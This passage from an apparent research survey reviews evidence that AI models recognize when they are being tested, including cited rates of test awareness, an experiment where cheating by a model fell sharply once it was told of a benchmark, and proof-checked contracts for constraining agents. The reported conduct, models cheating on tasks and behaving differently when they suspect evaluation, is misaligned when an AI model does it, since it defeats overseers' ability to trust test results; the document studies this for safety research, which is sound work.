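Developers' own reports show that awareness of being tested is common in recent models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of its next system card, which reports still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

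Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal workings. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores how strongly awareness shaped the model's choices. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and argues that Anthropic's system card gives little indication of how much awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

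The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had only modest effects on behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes research in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In other experiments, manipulating test awareness changed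 safety-relevant behavior, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model.

Removing the transcripts in which a model mentions a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. Some evaluators have withheld their conclusions instead. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent the model's behavior in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

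A firm with a copy of the policy can avoid the problem for single actions by replaying recorded real situations. If the copy receives exactly the same input, including the contents of its memory, it cannot tell the replay from the original. Once the agent acts and a simulator has to respond, the responses can contain cues that the situation is simulated. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Other models produced the original conversations, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference.

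The firm can also measure how often a known cue changes the policy's decisions by applying Couteau and colleagues' rule for pairs to two versions of each situation, one with the cue and one without. The experiment with Fable 5.2 used a similar comparison. A low rate would show that this cue matters little on average, but the policy might still respond to a cue that nobody tested.

### Commitments between agents

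A commitment is credible if the other party has good reason to believe that the agent will keep it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the closest published work on credible commitments between AI agents, proposes a system in which the parties write a formal contract and the agent must prove that each individual action respects it. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. The agent has no other way to act on anything the contract protects.

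In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agency earns a commission from a hotel rated 5, but its agent can't book that hotel because no valid proof exists that the booking respects the contract, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee until the agent proves that the hotel bookings are complete and the consulate has granted the visa.

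Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold throughout, even for a malicious agent. The parties have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal descriptions of the agent's tools, but not the agent. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in an audit, whether it recognizes tests, or which situation its owner picks. But the system can't certify that an agent would accept an equal split in 60% of situations, because this claim includes situations that may never arise. The parties must also express their agreement formally, although they can appoint a fixed expert, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, for judgements that no formula captures.

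Related proposals also concern individual actions or messages. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) suggests attaching to an agent's action a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies a formal policy. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) covers proofs that an agent has permission to make a particular request. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* covers the data agents exchange and explicitly excludes the models.

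None of these works uses PAC verification or proofs of proximity to certify an agent's policy to another agent. That application is an inference from the theorems, which hold for any policy and evaluation rule that meet their assumptions. The theorems don't address whether agents with such certificates would reach better agreements, which is an empirical question.
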